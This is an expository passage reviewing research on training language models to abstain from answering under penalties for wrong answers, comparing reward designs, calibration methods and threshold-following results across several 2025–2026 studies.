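Training experiments give more direct evidence. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. Some copies earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Others faced a penalty for wrong answers that matched a threshold t in the prompt. The test gave 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so answering still broke even when the chance of being right was t. At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the copies trained with the penalty averaged 0.03 on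 new trivia questions, and those trained on accuracy averaged −0.13. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, they averaged −0.04 and −0.35 respectively.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why a right-or-wrong reward can't teach a model to withhold answers. If one response in a group of two admits ignorance and the other invents a fact, both earn −1, so training favors neither. If "I don't know" earns 0, it beats the group's average and becomes more likely. When the other response is correct, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less likely. The penalty for a wrong answer is always 1, so a model trained this way learns a single confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering.

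In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared this kind of training with methods that leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards which answers to show. For one method, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the response on 500 questions. For another, they trained a separate copy of the model to check answers, using cross-entropy on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The test thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, were not used in the reinforcement learning.

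| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score, trivia | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Trained with a fixed penalty (t = 0.75) | 31.9% | 14.4% | 53.7% | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Trained with a penalty matching the prompt | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Calibrated confidence | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 0.02 | −0.03 |
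| Separate answer checker | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On the trivia questions, training with the matching penalty removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers but also over half of the right ones. The checker made even fewer errors and kept more right answers. It took about 40 minutes of computing time per training run, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than withholding every answer.

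The automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers, so it marked some correct answers wrong. When a reviewer went through 150 responses by hand and corrected the labels, the checker's lead on trivia hardly changed.

### Why models ignored the threshold

The prompt's threshold had little effect. When it was raised from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points in the models whose penalty had matched the prompt, and by 2.2 points in those with a fixed penalty. Wu and colleagues had earlier put a random threshold in each training prompt and the matching penalty in the reward, but their model's error rate also barely changed with the threshold.

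He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced that failure to a step in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses say "I don't know" and score 0, while two are wrong and score −L. The average reward is −L/4, so each wrong answer is 0.75L below it. The standard deviation is 0.43L, so each wrong answer ends up with −1.73 whatever the value of L, and a wrong answer at t = 0.9 counts no more than one at t = 0.5. The size of the penalty affects the result only in groups that contain right, wrong and withheld answers, and these were rare.

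He and colleagues removed the division, as Turtel and colleagues had done when they compared five scoring rules for forecasts. The largest penalties then dominated training and made it unstable, so He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. At t = 0.9, this shrinks the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. Their ratio stays the same, so the break-even point does too.

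With this method, a single model with about 4 billion parameters learned to follow the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of withheld answers went from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered went from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Per 100 questions, that is roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers at the low threshold, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. The 81% accuracy is still well short of the 90% requested in the prompt. On competition mathematics, the model also responded smoothly to thresholds up to 0.95, although it was trained only on thresholds up to 0.9.

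This may also explain the weak response in the experiments by Terven and colleagues. They also left out the division, but they used payoffs of 1 − t and −t throughout, which is the same as keeping b at 1. When He and colleagues kept b at 1, the model again failed to tell the thresholds apart. The training budgets also differed greatly, with 504 questions in one case and 30,000 in the other.

### Models that withhold too much

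Penalties can also teach a model to stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics, where it began with 70.1% of its answers right. At that accuracy, the average payoff from answering is zero when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34 times the reward for a right one. After training at 1.25 times this break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of problems, but at four times the break-even penalty it stopped answering.

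Their explanation is that two processes compete. Training makes the model's answers more accurate, which raises the expected payoff of answering, but each update toward "I don't know" on one problem also makes that response more likely on others. If withholding spreads fast enough, the model gives too few answers to improve. With a penalty four times the break-even level, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least 90%, but a model that judged each problem separately would still have answered the easy ones.

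A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with the scoring rule stated. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of withheld answers from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

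The models were withholding answers that would have earned points. At t = 0.5, they gave about 6 right answers and 1 wrong answer per 100 questions. Moon took each model's best guess, asked the model whether the guess was correct, calibrated the response on the same set of questions, and showed only guesses with a probability of being correct above 0.5. That gave about 33 right and 13 wrong answers, which raised the score at a penalty of 1 from about 5 to about 20 points per 100 questions.

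A high rate of "I don't know" is weak evidence that a model is basing its decision to answer on how likely it is to be right. Larger models seem to follow thresholds somewhat better, as the four leading models on SimpleQA did, but still not closely. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o withheld 47% of its answers at a threshold of only 10%.

### Stated confidence and behavior

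At a threshold of t = 0.9, a model should answer if it says it is 95% sure but not if it says it is 60% sure. In Moon's tests, the models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Their stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, so it did little to separate the questions they should answer from those they should not.

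Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04 with a question attached and 0.18 when given the same comparison without one.

Fine-tuning one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples of when to answer at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 didn't produce a consistent rule. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the answer rate to more than 93%. Training at four thresholds instead of two made the answer rate fall as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still stopped the model from abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B did better. In a test with one training run, it scored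 above "always withhold" at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen in training.

### Asking for a probability

The alternative is to have the model give an answer with a probability c that it is right, and to let the user apply the threshold. This is ex post weighting again, and a proper rule can train it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and the user sees the answer only if c is at least t. Adding up the scores over every threshold and doubling the total, which gave the Brier score for the lender, gives

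right: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong: −c²

One payoff rule gives 1 point for a right answer and, whether the answer is right or wrong, subtracts the Brier score of the stated probability. A model that honestly states its chance q of being right earns q² on average, so on average it never loses points by offering its best guess. This rule trains the model for all confidence thresholds equally, while a fixed penalty for wrong answers trains it for only one.

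Damani et al. proposed this reward under the name RLCR. He et al. compared it with their own method, which puts the threshold in the prompt, and with training on accuracy alone. The score is the average payoff over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold.

| Training | Score, 4B model | Shortfall, 4B | Score, 30B model | Shortfall, 30B |
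|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.167 | 0.049 | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Probability under a proper rule | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.236 | 0.025 |
| Threshold in the prompt | 0.214 | 0.013 | 0.261 | 0.001 |

Each approach scored better at one model size, and neither noticeably reduced the number of questions the model could answer when it had to. A stated probability lets a user change the threshold without asking again. But the model trained to state probabilities used only multiples of 10%, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 had the same effect.

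Training a separate model for each penalty may still be best when the stakes are high and fixed, as for a lender with one unchanging set of payoffs. Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues in which, at high penalties, such models beat a confidence threshold applied after training.

Neither approach works reliably on unfamiliar subjects. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the 30B models were right on fewer than 10% of questions when they had to answer. The model given the threshold in its prompt scored −0.13. The model that stated probabilities scored −0.31, the same as the model trained on accuracy alone. All three would have scored higher by withholding every answer.

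In Moon's tests, confidence calibrated on one set of questions also did not transfer reliably to another. When Moon calibrated the models on trivia and tested them on PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones, they answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if they had answered none. Models calibrated on PopQA and tested on trivia were too cautious and withheld some right answers, but they still beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5.
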